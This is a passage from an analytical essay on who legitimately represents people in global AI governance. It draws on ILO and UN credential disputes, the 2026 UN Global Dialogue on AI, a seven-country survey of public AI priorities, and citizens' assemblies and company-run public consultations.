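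The constitution adds a penalty that gives employers and workers each a reason to care whether the other side has a delegate. If a state names no workers' delegate, or the conference rejects the one it names, the employers' delegate may speak but not vote.

### The Dutch workers' delegate

In 1921 the Netherlands had several union federations, the largest with about 219,000 members. The government chose a Catholic trade unionist as workers' delegate with the agreement of three smaller federations, which together had about 282,000. The largest federation objected that it was the most representative and had not agreed to the choice. The conference admitted the delegate but asked for a legal opinion. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave its first advisory opinion on the case in 1922.

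The court sided with the government because the rule refers to "organizations" in the plural and the delegate represents all the workers of a country. If only the largest federation counted, one with 110,000 members could overrule five that had 100,000 each and agreed on a candidate. The court said a government should ideally get the agreement of all the most representative organisations. If it cannot, it should seek the agreement that best represents the country's workers. The court considered membership an important measure of representativeness, but not the only one.

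The court also held that the duty to seek agreement is legal, not just moral. Others may therefore review the choice that governments make.

### How well the ILO's test has worked

The two-thirds rule has protected delegates from being removed for political reasons, but it has also protected some who probably should have been removed. From 1923 the workers' group repeatedly objected to the workers' delegate from Fascist Italy, where the regime controlled the unions, but the conference kept seating him. After the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, the conference seated Soviet employers' delegates, although the state owned the enterprises they managed.

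The United States left the ILO in 1977, and one of its reasons was that such delegates did not represent workers or employers independently of their governments. It returned in 1980. The ILO thus lost its largest funder for more than two years partly because its test was too weak. Failing to check credentials properly can harm a forum, and this risk should be weighed against the fear that checking them could wreck it.

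In June 2021 the conference received two rival delegations from Myanmar. The army, which had seized power that February, named one, and the National Unity Government, which the ousted politicians had formed, named the other. The conference seated neither and left the question of who governed Myanmar to the UN General Assembly. The country's workers therefore had no delegate, even though the dispute was about its government.

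A more basic weakness of the ILO's test is that it only works where people are free to form the organisations it relies on. A government that jails the leaders of independent unions may be able to claim, correctly, that the unions it controls are the largest ones left. IndustriALL's *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026) reports that the legitimacy of Belarus's official delegation was challenged in the Credentials Committee. Aliaksandr Yarashuk, who leads the country's independent union congress, came to the conference after three and a half years in prison, while dozens of other union leaders were still being held.

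### A treaty on management by algorithm

On 12 June 2026 the same conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. According to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026), 406 delegates voted for it and 8 against, with 36 abstentions. It covers pay, safety, the classification of workers as employees or contractors, and algorithmic management, which is the use of software for jobs such as assigning tasks, setting pay or suspending workers' accounts.

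Governments, employers and unions negotiated the ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) for two years, according to Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*. The convention includes the use of "automated decision-making systems" in its definition of a digital labour platform. *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), a summary by the EU agency Eurofound, adds that the convention applies to both employees and the self-employed. Many of the people who label data for AI companies find work through such platforms, so it should protect them too if their countries ratify it.

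No platform had its own seat, so companies such as Uber could influence the text only through governments and employers' organisations, whose members also include many firms that don't run platforms. Many employers must have supported the treaty, because only 44 delegates voted against it or abstained, probably far fewer than the number of employers' delegates present. This is good evidence that a forum which checks credentials can agree on rules for how companies use AI.

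It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because only a few companies know how a frontier model behaves in training, while employers in every country know what it means to schedule shifts with software. The workers' side was also less representative than the rules suggest. IndustriALL estimates that there are more than 150 million platform workers, and few of them belong to the national unions that chose the delegates.

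### What the UN General Assembly checks

The UN General Assembly checks much less. A delegation needs a letter from its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, and a committee of nine states examines the letters. The United Nations' *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) records that by November 2024, two months after the session had opened, 84 states had sent formal letters, 106 had sent copies or notes from their missions, and Sierra Leone had sent nothing. The committee accepted the credentials of the first two groups, 190 states in all, on the understanding that the 106 would send formal letters later. The report does not discuss how any of the signatories had come to power.

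In 1974, however, the Assembly used this procedure to judge a government. It had already declared that South Africa's apartheid regime had no right to represent the country's people. On 30 September it voted 98 to 23, with 14 abstentions, to approve a committee report that rejected the delegation's credentials. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. expected in U.N* reports that the South Africans voted unchallenged a few minutes later. A month after that, France, Britain and the United States used their Security Council vetoes to block South Africa's expulsion.

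African states then asked the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, what the rejection meant in practice. The United Nations' *2281st Plenary Meeting* (1974) records the debate. Supporters of exclusion argued that turning delegates away for one session was not expulsion, so it did not need the Security Council's approval. John Scali, the American ambassador, replied that the UN Charter did not let the Assembly take away a member's rights in this way. He also thought exclusion would not work, because "History holds no example of a pariah State that reformed itself in exile."

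Bouteflika ruled that the South African delegation could not take part, and the Assembly upheld him by 91 votes to 22. South Africa remained a member but did not return to the Assembly until 1994, after Nelson Mandela's election. The country reformed while excluded, although the exclusion was only one of many pressures on it.

The case shows that a forum can judge a government and keep functioning. But the Assembly needed very little from South Africa's delegates, whereas an AI forum that excluded China would lose China's incident reports. The Assembly also applied its standard inconsistently, since many of the governments that voted to exclude South Africa had never won a free election. In 1982, states hostile to Israel tried to have its credentials rejected too, which is the kind of misuse that defenders of sovereign equality warn about. The Assembly voted not to consider the challenge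 after the United States threatened to leave the Assembly and withhold its payments.

### Two seats the UN has not settled

Since 2021 the Assembly has mostly deferred its decisions and so avoided judging governments. That year Myanmar's army and the Taliban in Afghanistan each tried to replace the ambassador appointed by the government it had overthrown. The committee put off both cases. Euronews (2021) reports that this left the existing ambassadors in place, as deferral had when the Taliban first ruled, from 1996 to 2001.

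Myanmar's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, still holds the country's seat at the United Nations. In September 2026 the military-backed government said he held the office illegitimately, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). It wants to replace him with a former colonel. On 2 December the UN credentials committee, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, again deferred its decision on who represents Myanmar, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026).

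In Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 civil society organisations welcome this as a "principled decision" that reflects the will of Myanmar's peoples. It may well reflect their will, but a deferral doesn't show that the committee accepted this reason. Deferral could also keep a fallen dictator's ambassador in office after voters had chosen a new government.

Afghanistan's seat is also still in dispute. An envoy of the fallen republic occupies it, and on 28 November 2026 Ariana News' *Tahawol* (2026) described the deadlock as ongoing. *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026) reports that the envoy did not address the Assembly in September 2026. The envoy has no treasury from which to pay Afghanistan's UN dues, and during the previous session the Assembly declined to exempt the country from the rule that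 takes away the vote of states with large unpaid dues.

Kyaw Moe Tun probably speaks for more of Myanmar's people than the former colonel would, but he cannot give orders to any ministry in the capital, so the government there could ignore his promise that Myanmar would report AI incidents. The generals could keep such a promise, but they have a poor claim to speak for the people they bomb. Because the UN recognises only one delegation per state, it cannot let one party speak for the people and another make promises for the government. An AI forum could do this by hearing the ambassador on what Myanmar's people need and asking the generals only for promises about their own conduct.

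### Chambers and conflict-of-interest rules

The Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental groups, timber companies and others founded in 1993, avoids asking whom its members represent. Each member joins an environmental, social or economic chamber according to its interests. Every chamber has a third of the votes however many members it has, so timber companies cannot increase their chamber's share by signing up more companies. If the economic chamber had 600 members and the social chamber had 200, a social member's vote would on average count three times as much as an economic member's. Within each chamber, members from richer countries have half of the votes and members from poorer countries have the other half.

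A member's interests are much easier to check than its mandate. Nobody has to establish whether forest villagers chose the charity that speaks about them. But equal chambers therefore balance interests without showing that anyone is represented. They also haven't prevented members from leaving. Greenpeace International left in 2018, complaining that the council's certificates did not reliably protect forests everywhere.

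If a laboratory could fund a research group that then sat with civil society, it could easily cheat an AI forum with equal chambers. The World Health Organization (WHO) tries to prevent this kind of cheating with its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its member states adopted in 2016. The framework sorts outside organisations into non-governmental organisations, companies, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. The WHO treats a charity as part of the private sector if companies have enough influence over it. Organisations must disclose their funding and governance, and staff check them for conflicts of interest. International business associations can obtain "official relations", the status that lets outsiders attend meetings of the WHO's governing bodies without a vote, but individual companies cannot.

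Developing countries pressed hardest for these rules. The legal scholar Daugirdas explains in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that by 2012 the Gates Foundation gave the WHO more money than any member state except the United States. The foundation earmarked nearly all of it for projects it had chosen. Developing countries saw the rules as a way to take back control of health policy from private donors. They had similar complaints about the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where some campaign groups from rich countries had a stronger voice than many small states.

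Checking credentials can also help weaker countries. For those without a frontier laboratory, rules on company money could be one of the few protections against being outspent. But authoritarian governments have their own reasons to limit outsiders. Daugirdas cites a study which found that the average level of democracy among an organisation's members best predicted how open it was to private participants. A government could use disclosure rules to keep out human rights campaigners, for example by treating every foreign grant as a conflict of interest. Publishing the reasons for each refusal would make this harder.

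### What a test could examine

The ILO can test whether an employers' delegate represents other employers because the delegate claims to speak for them. A laboratory speaks only for itself, so it would automatically pass that test. It is more useful to check whether the laboratory will keep its promises and whether it has influence over other participants.

Anthropic's trust and founders, and OpenAI's foundation, could affect whether a chief executive's promise lasts, so a forum could ask to see the documents that set out their powers. It could also ask which other participants a company funds or partly owns. For example, Amazon, Google and Anthropic all have seats on the AI for Good Global Commission, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic. The Commission shouldn't count them as three independent voices on how to regulate Anthropic.

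A forum could instead give the industry a single delegate, as the ILO does for employers in each country. It would then face the Dutch problem, because counting companies would favour start-ups, while counting computing power would favour a few laboratories. Following the 1922 opinion, the forum could seek a delegate that several different associations agreed on, rather than let the largest companies choose alone. But the five developers that Pielemeier and colleagues compared disagree about whether anyone should be able to block a release, so the delegate would also have to report dissent.

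| Who is speaking | What a forum could check | What a failure would limit |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory, for itself | Who can reverse its promises; whether it kept earlier ones; whom it funds or partly owns | Which promises it may sign |
| A delegate for the AI industry | Which companies and associations agreed to the choice, and which objected | The right to speak for the industry |
| A union or patients' group | How members choose and remove its leaders; who pays for it | The right to speak for its members |
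| A government | Who signed the letter; which promises still need a vote at home | Which promises it may sign |

Most of these checks rely on documents, so they leave less room for political judgment than a ruling on whether a government is legitimate. But they would do little about unelected governments, and the older institutions offer no good model for dealing with those. The ILO does not check whether voters chose the government delegates, and the General Assembly has either accepted governments with little scrutiny, excluded one that most members detested, or deferred the decision.

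### Who would run the test

A host government would be a poor choice to run the test because it might have a dispute with one of the companies. The Pentagon, for example, blacklisted Anthropic in 2026. A committee of states that included both the United States and China might put off difficult cases for years, as the UN's credentials committee has with Myanmar. The staff of an international agency could collect the documents, but some agencies have conflicts of interest. The ITU, for example, receives membership fees from technology companies. Nur Laiq argues in NYU CIC's *ReGroup* that the UN should work with the tech sector but will need strict conflict-of-interest rules to avoid "institutional capture".

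The ILO's division of labour seems the best starting point. Staff could publish the documents, and anyone affected could object, including a company's employees and competitors. A small committee with members from governments, companies and affected groups would report on each objection, but excluding a participant would require the agreement of two-thirds of the whole forum. The committee's company member would have to stand aside in cases about a rival or an investor, which might be difficult in such a small industry.

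Exclusion would probably be rare, so much of the benefit would come from disclosure. Even so, an AI forum could copy the ILO's penalty for an empty seat. If nobody had properly chosen a delegate for data labellers, the companies could speak but not propose text until somebody did. This would give the companies a reason to help fill the seat, though the forum would need to make sure they did not put someone on their own payroll in it.

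## Whether governments carry the priorities of the people affected

A properly authorized minister can still negotiate for something the people she represents don't want. Authority passes through many steps between a voter and a UN text, so some of what people want probably gets lost, but how much is an empirical question. The best evidence so far comes from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a survey experiment in seven countries, though neither was designed to answer that question.

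### Two days in Geneva

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, to help meet the UN's development goals and close digital divides. It listed seven themes: safe and trustworthy systems; gaps in capacity; the social, economic and cultural effects of AI; compatibility between countries' approaches; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. The Dialogue may last at most two days a year. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The co-chairs for the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, were Rein Tammsaar and Egriselda López, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador.

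Sources disagree about how many people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the summary's figures of more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 from nearly 170 states, citing the United Nations' *FAQ*, which now also gives 3,000. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend, but neither source explains them.

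According to the co-chairs' figures, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent nobody to the Dialogue. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), two researchers at Digital Futures Lab, single out the United States, which stayed outside the Dialogue or at its edge. The other governments could not put whatever priorities they brought to Geneva to the government with the most power over the leading AI laboratories.

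The right to speak varied by session. The table is based on the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, which set out the plan before the meeting.

| Session | Who could speak |
|---|---|
| Governmental plenary, on both days | Heads of delegation and other senior officials; everyone else could listen |
| Multistakeholder plenary, first day | Governments, companies, civil society, academics and international bodies, through a moderator |
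| Scientific panel's report | The panel's co-chairs, then brief comments from other members, governments and stakeholders |
| Four thematic discussions | Invited panellists, then governments and stakeholders who had signed up; one state and one stakeholder co-chaired each |
| "Dialogue of Dialogues", second day | Governments and stakeholders, through a moderator |

Governments had more time to themselves than they shared with others in plenary. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave them two hours alone on the first morning, followed by a one-hour mixed session. On the second afternoon, the government and mixed sessions each had 90 minutes, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Outsiders did get some prominent slots, including a keynote in the closing mixed session by APC (2026), an international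 network of civil society groups that work on technology. But nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, so a Kenyan data labeller would have needed an organisation to send her.

Participants did not vote on anything, but the co-chairs' summary names four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces: that AI holds promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks; that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can benefit; that human rights matter throughout, especially the protection of children; and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

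The summary contains the co-chairs' own observations, which the governments did not negotiate. The United Nations presents this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part "on equal footing". Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that a summary nobody negotiated carries less political weight. Both points are right, and they are connected, because it was easy to treat Estonia and China as equals in Geneva when nothing either country said there committed anyone.

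### Why governments may have put capacity first

Before the meeting, the co-chairs asked governments, organisations and individuals for written submissions and received 1,532. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

According to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group whose answers put capacity-building first, meaning the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. This difference seems to bear directly on representation, but the ITU gives no numbers for each group, so the difference could be large or come down to a handful of submissions.

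One reading is that governments went to Geneva with priorities their people don't share. Aneja and Gupta give this some support when they criticise the Dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is good in itself, which leaves out who gains when a risky technology spreads. A ministry that asks for data centres may be thinking more of suppliers, or of its own prestige, than of farmers. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence also include capacity, which was the governments' first choice. Safety, the other groups' first choice, is not a separate area, although it had its own thematic discussion, and it appears only if one counts the remark about weighing risks. However, participants may have disagreed too much about safety for the co-chairs to report any convergence.

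The wording of the question suggests a more innocent explanation. The submission by the OECD (2026) shows that the form asked respondents to choose up to four of the seven themes for "active engagement by your entity". The answers therefore show where organisations plan to work, which may not be what they think matters most. Togo's government can run a training programme but has no frontier laboratory to inspect, whereas a university can test models from anywhere. Since respondents could pick four themes, many governments that chose capacity-building may have chosen safety too.

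Governments may also have considered what the UN can deliver. The three international lawyers writing in EJIL: Talk! read the delegations' statements and concluded that universal access to AI was the one recurring theme that fitted the UN's mandate and could produce commitments. A government worried about dangerous models might reasonably raise them with Washington and ask the UN for training. The two priorities also overlap, since a health ministry that hires engineers to check diagnostic software both builds capacity and makes patients safer.

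The most serious problem is that the groups being compared with governments are mostly companies, universities and campaigners who chose to write in, rather than the public. One of them, the technology trade association CCIA, asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments" (CCIA, 2026). Most governments in the UN represent developing countries, where ordinary people might well put capacity first themselves. To find out, researchers would have to compare each government with its own population. The submissions are public, so researchers could put the same seven themes to a sample of Ghanaians, for example, and compare their answers with what Ghana's government asked for. Until somebody does this, the consultation mainly shows that governments and organised groups wanted different things from the UN, which is weak evidence that governments fail to represent their people.

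### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did survey the public for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, though not about the same themes. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They used a *conjoint experiment*, which asks people to choose between packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Unlike an ordinary question about whether people favour safety, this method makes them trade one good thing against another.

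Each package was a proposal for regulating AI. It aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety from harm by AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. After reading a short text on the benefits and risks, respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both.

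Safety mattered most to respondents. Across all pairs, they chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference, because in roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and respondents had to choose on other grounds. Where the aims differed, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large, at around three points each.

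These averages hide a good deal of disagreement between countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Leaned to safety, but not significantly | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
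| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

Each country supplied about 2,000 respondents, so the combined figures also seem to give Germany the same weight as India, much as the UN does. India and China have nearly four-fifths of the seven countries' population and the weakest preferences for safety, so the 12-point gap would almost certainly be smaller if every person counted equally.

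Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to rules made by firms because their states are less equipped to govern complex technology. If so, the governments that asked for capacity in Geneva may also need it to earn their citizens' trust as regulators. This is speculative, but it is another reason not to assume that capacity and safety are competing priorities.

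### Agreeing with people and answering to them

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' approaches do not match what citizens want. They find the EU's approach closest to the general pattern and the American one furthest from it. The United States had emphasised innovation and left much to the market, while American respondents preferred safety and rules made by government. This is the clearest sign in the survey that a government is not carrying its people's priorities, although the fieldwork came before the Trump administration began examining some models ahead of release. There is no such conflict over international rules, since American respondents had no clear preference for them.

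Lundgren and Tallberg find that China's approach departs from citizens' preferences on the level and, to some extent, the aim of regulation, but they compare it with the pattern across all seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules made by government, and their lean towards safety was too small to rule out chance. Beijing's approach therefore looks like a fairly good fit for people in China.

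On this evidence, an unelected government may match its public's priorities better than an elected one does. The Chinese government may have created some of that match, because it controls much of what people in China read about AI, and respondents there may be careful about what they tell a survey company. But even a genuine match would not amount to internal legitimacy, because the government could ignore its citizens if their opinion later turned sharply towards safety.

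The public's priorities might get lost even in a well-run democracy. In an exploratory comparison, highly educated respondents with high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did. Ministers, diplomats and executives mostly come from this group, so even a conscientious negotiator who relied on her own sense of what people want would probably underestimate how much they care about safety.

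Support for international rules was stronger for warfare than for policing or the workplace, yet the General Assembly confined the Dialogue to non-military AI. States do discuss autonomous weapons in other UN talks. Aneja and Gupta found that domestic surveillance was also largely missing from the Dialogue, which is harder to justify because nothing in the resolution excluded it. Many governments would also rather not hear from their citizens about surveillance.

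This evidence has limits. People who pick a proposal in a survey have not authorized anyone to negotiate for them, and they might change their minds after hearing the arguments. The survey company recruited from online panels, which miss people who are offline. Innovation and capacity are different, so a South African could prefer safety to innovation and still want trained engineers more than either. The experiment also asked who should develop the rules, not who should take part in negotiations. An Indian who had no preference between governments and firms did not necessarily want Microsoft to have a vote at the UN, and a German who wanted governments to write the rules might still want companies present to answer questions.

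### What lawyers and campaigners made of the Dialogue

The most favourable assessment comes from ICNL's *Five Questions on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an interview with Zach Lampell, a lawyer at a centre for non-profit law. Lampell valued having ministers, companies, journalists and campaigners discuss AI in the same room. He was struck by how far leaders agreed that AI should be human-centred and operate within the rule of law, though he thought progress was slower than many campaigners would like.

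A legal analysis on EJIL: Talk! found much less agreement in the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights, and neither did the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries. The two accounts are compatible because almost any government can accept the phrase "human-centred".

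Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, through which small states gain influence by speaking together. However, a joint statement has to leave out whatever some members reject, so a Uruguayan's concern about rights could appear in her own government's speech but not in the group's statement.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as a beginning, but thought that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part in it and that outsiders had few chances to deal with governments directly. The second complaint matters most here, because a farmers' group that can question its own minister in public may find out whether the ministry asked for what farmers need, and it learns much less from a prepared speech. The organisers could grant several of the coalitions' requests, such as help with visas and two weeks'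 notice of changes to a panel, without any government giving up power. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the same network, calls for more openness about how the agenda is set.

Aneja and Gupta doubt that better meetings would be enough. They credit the Dialogue with bringing complaints about concentrated corporate power into a high-level forum, but argue that it seldom identified who was responsible for the harms it discussed and had no authority to make anyone act. They want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities, and regional forums that meet regularly and have their own resources.

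The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will make these questions more pressing. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments on the "common understandings", which will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Because governments will be agreeing on a text this time, any priorities they leave out will be harder to add later. They could reduce this risk with little effort by publishing their positions beforehand and naming the groups they had consulted, though that would still favour people who belong to organised groups. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) presents a submission, made partly for the Citizens' Track launched beside the Dialogue, that urged the UN to draw on the public's own desire to take part.

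## Whether citizens' assemblies can supply the missing representation

A Kenyan data labeller who belongs to no union or campaign group would gain little if governments named the groups they had consulted. Supporters of citizens' assemblies want to reach people like her by drawing participants by lot from the whole population. Others would consult very many people online. Negotiators can learn from both methods, but it is less clear that either allows a few people to speak for everyone else.

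### From an invitation to a recommendation

Organisers usually invite a large random group, then draw members from those who accept so that the assembly matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. This matching is called *stratification*. For the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, in French-speaking Switzerland, the federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 40 people took part.

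The second step is necessary because most people decline, and those who accept tend to be better educated and more interested in politics. But organisers can only correct for traits they measure. If people who distrust institutions throw the letter away, they can be underrepresented even in an assembly that has the right number of young women from small towns.

Members then hear from experts and question them. Facilitators run small-group discussions, keeping confident speakers from dominating and staying out of the argument themselves. The members then draft recommendations and vote on them. The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals, which centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

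Members of a citizens' assembly cannot sanction each other's countries or cancel each other's contracts, so an assembly comes closer than most summits to Habermas's condition that only reasons should count. However, whoever picks the question and the experts still has considerable power over the result.

### Why a sample might speak for people who never chose it

Defenders of selection by lot point out that everyone has a roughly equal chance of a seat, which is not true of elections or summits. Members also don't have to please donors or win re-election. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, adds that a random sample can show what the public would think if it had time to study an issue. Most people will never read a draft rule on AI incidents, but a few hundred could read one on behalf of the rest.

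Random selection gives an assembly part of what internal legitimacy requires. Its members are fairly chosen, but people outside the assembly cannot instruct or dismiss them. An elected body can partly make up for this by authorizing the lottery, as legislatures do for juries and as Ireland's parliament did for a citizens' assembly in 2016. No elected world body exists to authorize a global assembly. The UN General Assembly could set one up, but many of the governments voting for it would have no democratic authority to pass on.

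An assembly's size also affects which groups have members. A random global assembly of 100 should have about 18 Indian members, but the chance that it includes an Estonian is under 2%. A group that makes up 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of having no member. With 1,000 members, that chance falls almost to zero, though Estonia would still probably have no member.

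An assembly of 100 people could find most of the main arguments, which is what Dryzek and Niemeyer want from a chamber of discourses. Its votes would give only a rough estimate of the share of humanity that favours a rule, because chance could move the result by about ten percentage points either way. It would probably include no data labellers, so they would need reserved seats or an assembly of their own.

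### The Global Assembly of 2021

The first global citizens' assembly discussed climate change. Its organisers drew 100 points on the globe from a NASA database of population density, according to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. Community organisations near each point recruited potential members and helped those selected with translation, internet access and payment. Members spent 68 hours together online over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six, and 98 of the 100 stayed to the end. A team of more than 50 people supported them, according to the Global Assembly's facilitation guide.

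Members of the Global Assembly presented a declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, in November 2021. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of the assembly, describes members in its glossary as people who "represented only themselves" but together approximated a sample of humanity. Dryzek, who wrote the foreword, thinks the assembly proved that ordinary people from around the world can discuss a complex problem productively. The difficulties he lists are that the organisers relied on English as the common language, some members lived in war zones or had poor internet access, and some thought their task was to learn rather than to deliberate.

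The Global Assembly seems to have had little effect on the climate negotiations. Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025) report in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* that early assessments found limited impact, partly because the event was hard to organise and climate governance is complex. They think future organisers need to plan an assembly's links with other institutions as carefully as its internal discussions. Negotiators can ignore the members if these links are too weak, and officials can co-opt them if the links are too tight. Conway-Lamb and colleagues favour links in several directions, so that members and institutions can respond to each other.

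The question may also have limited the assembly's influence. Members had to say what a fair and effective human response to climate change and ecological damage would be. *The Core Assembly process*, also from the Global Assembly, attributes this question to a committee of experts. Governments can agree with almost any answer to it and change nothing. An AI assembly might have more effect if it considered a choice that negotiators had to make, such as how long a laboratory may keep an incident secret while it repairs the fault. Members could have a useful opinion on that without being engineers.

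### The Citizens' Track on AI

Civil society groups launched the Citizens' Track in Geneva in July 2026, during the UN Global Dialogue. They want the results of public deliberation to reach international AI talks regularly. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls on leaders to create "docking points", where negotiators would have to hear and consider what citizens had recommended. The term comes from the Global Assembly, whose organisers used it for their links with COP26.

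At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026), the British organisation acting as interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, was aiming for hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue, with shared teaching materials and training for facilitators. It had no dedicated budget for the next steps. In September the track was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies. If local groups recruit their own participants, the assemblies will bring in many new voices, but they won't be a random sample, however many meet.

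Davies set out several designs in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study based on interviews and workshops. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports, or a separate global assembly could deal with AI alone. Organisers could also hold linked dialogues in many countries, use technology to collect views from many more people, or add AI to the agenda of other assemblies. The last option would be easier now that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly exists. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* reports that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed its launch in 2024.

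A single global assembly lets an Indian and an American argue with each other, but it leaves out nearly every local community. Linked dialogues reach more communities but give people from different countries less chance to argue with each other, and whoever combines the results gains considerable influence. For the UN talks in May 2027, a citizens' review looks most useful because members could comment on the governments' draft "common understandings" line by line. Connected by Data's *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also proposes that the Dialogue frame questions for the public to discuss between sessions. Governments would then find it harder to dismiss the answers as irrelevant, although they could avoid asking awkward questions.

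### When companies ask the public

AI companies began running public consultations before the UN did. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. They did not meet or hear from experts, so this was closer to a structured survey than an assembly. Anthropic then trained a test model on the rules with the broadest support. This model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own rules.

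Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses *Deliberative Polling*, in which a random sample answers the same questionnaire before and after studying and discussing the issues, to measure how opinion changes. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for their users. The forum involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve the final action.

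Claudia Chwalisz, who leads DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, considers these exercises useful but does not regard them as democratic oversight. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports her objections that the laboratories set the agenda, that the results do not bind them, and that some exercises filter out people who know little about AI. She asks whether organisations can ever commission genuine oversight of themselves, or whether these exercises are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

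The Stanford forum's questions give her some support. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, and both assume that companies will release agents. A company shows that it takes the public seriously mainly by changing its plans, but Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities.

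The organisers can reply that they did not leave the evidence to the companies. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* adds that laboratories are already making these choices by default, so refusing to work with them would leave the public with even less influence. A Meta representative, discussing the company's forums, told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real".

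This is a good answer to the charge that the exercises are worthless, but it does not answer the complaint about power. Although Anthropic had already tried public input, a small internal team wrote the new principles it published for its Claude models in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) proposes a scale for judging how fully an organisation has handed a decision to a democratic process. Most company exercises would presumably rank low, but they could rank higher if a company announced beforehand which decision was open, let participants add questions, and promised to follow the result within stated limits.

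### Consulting people through chatbots

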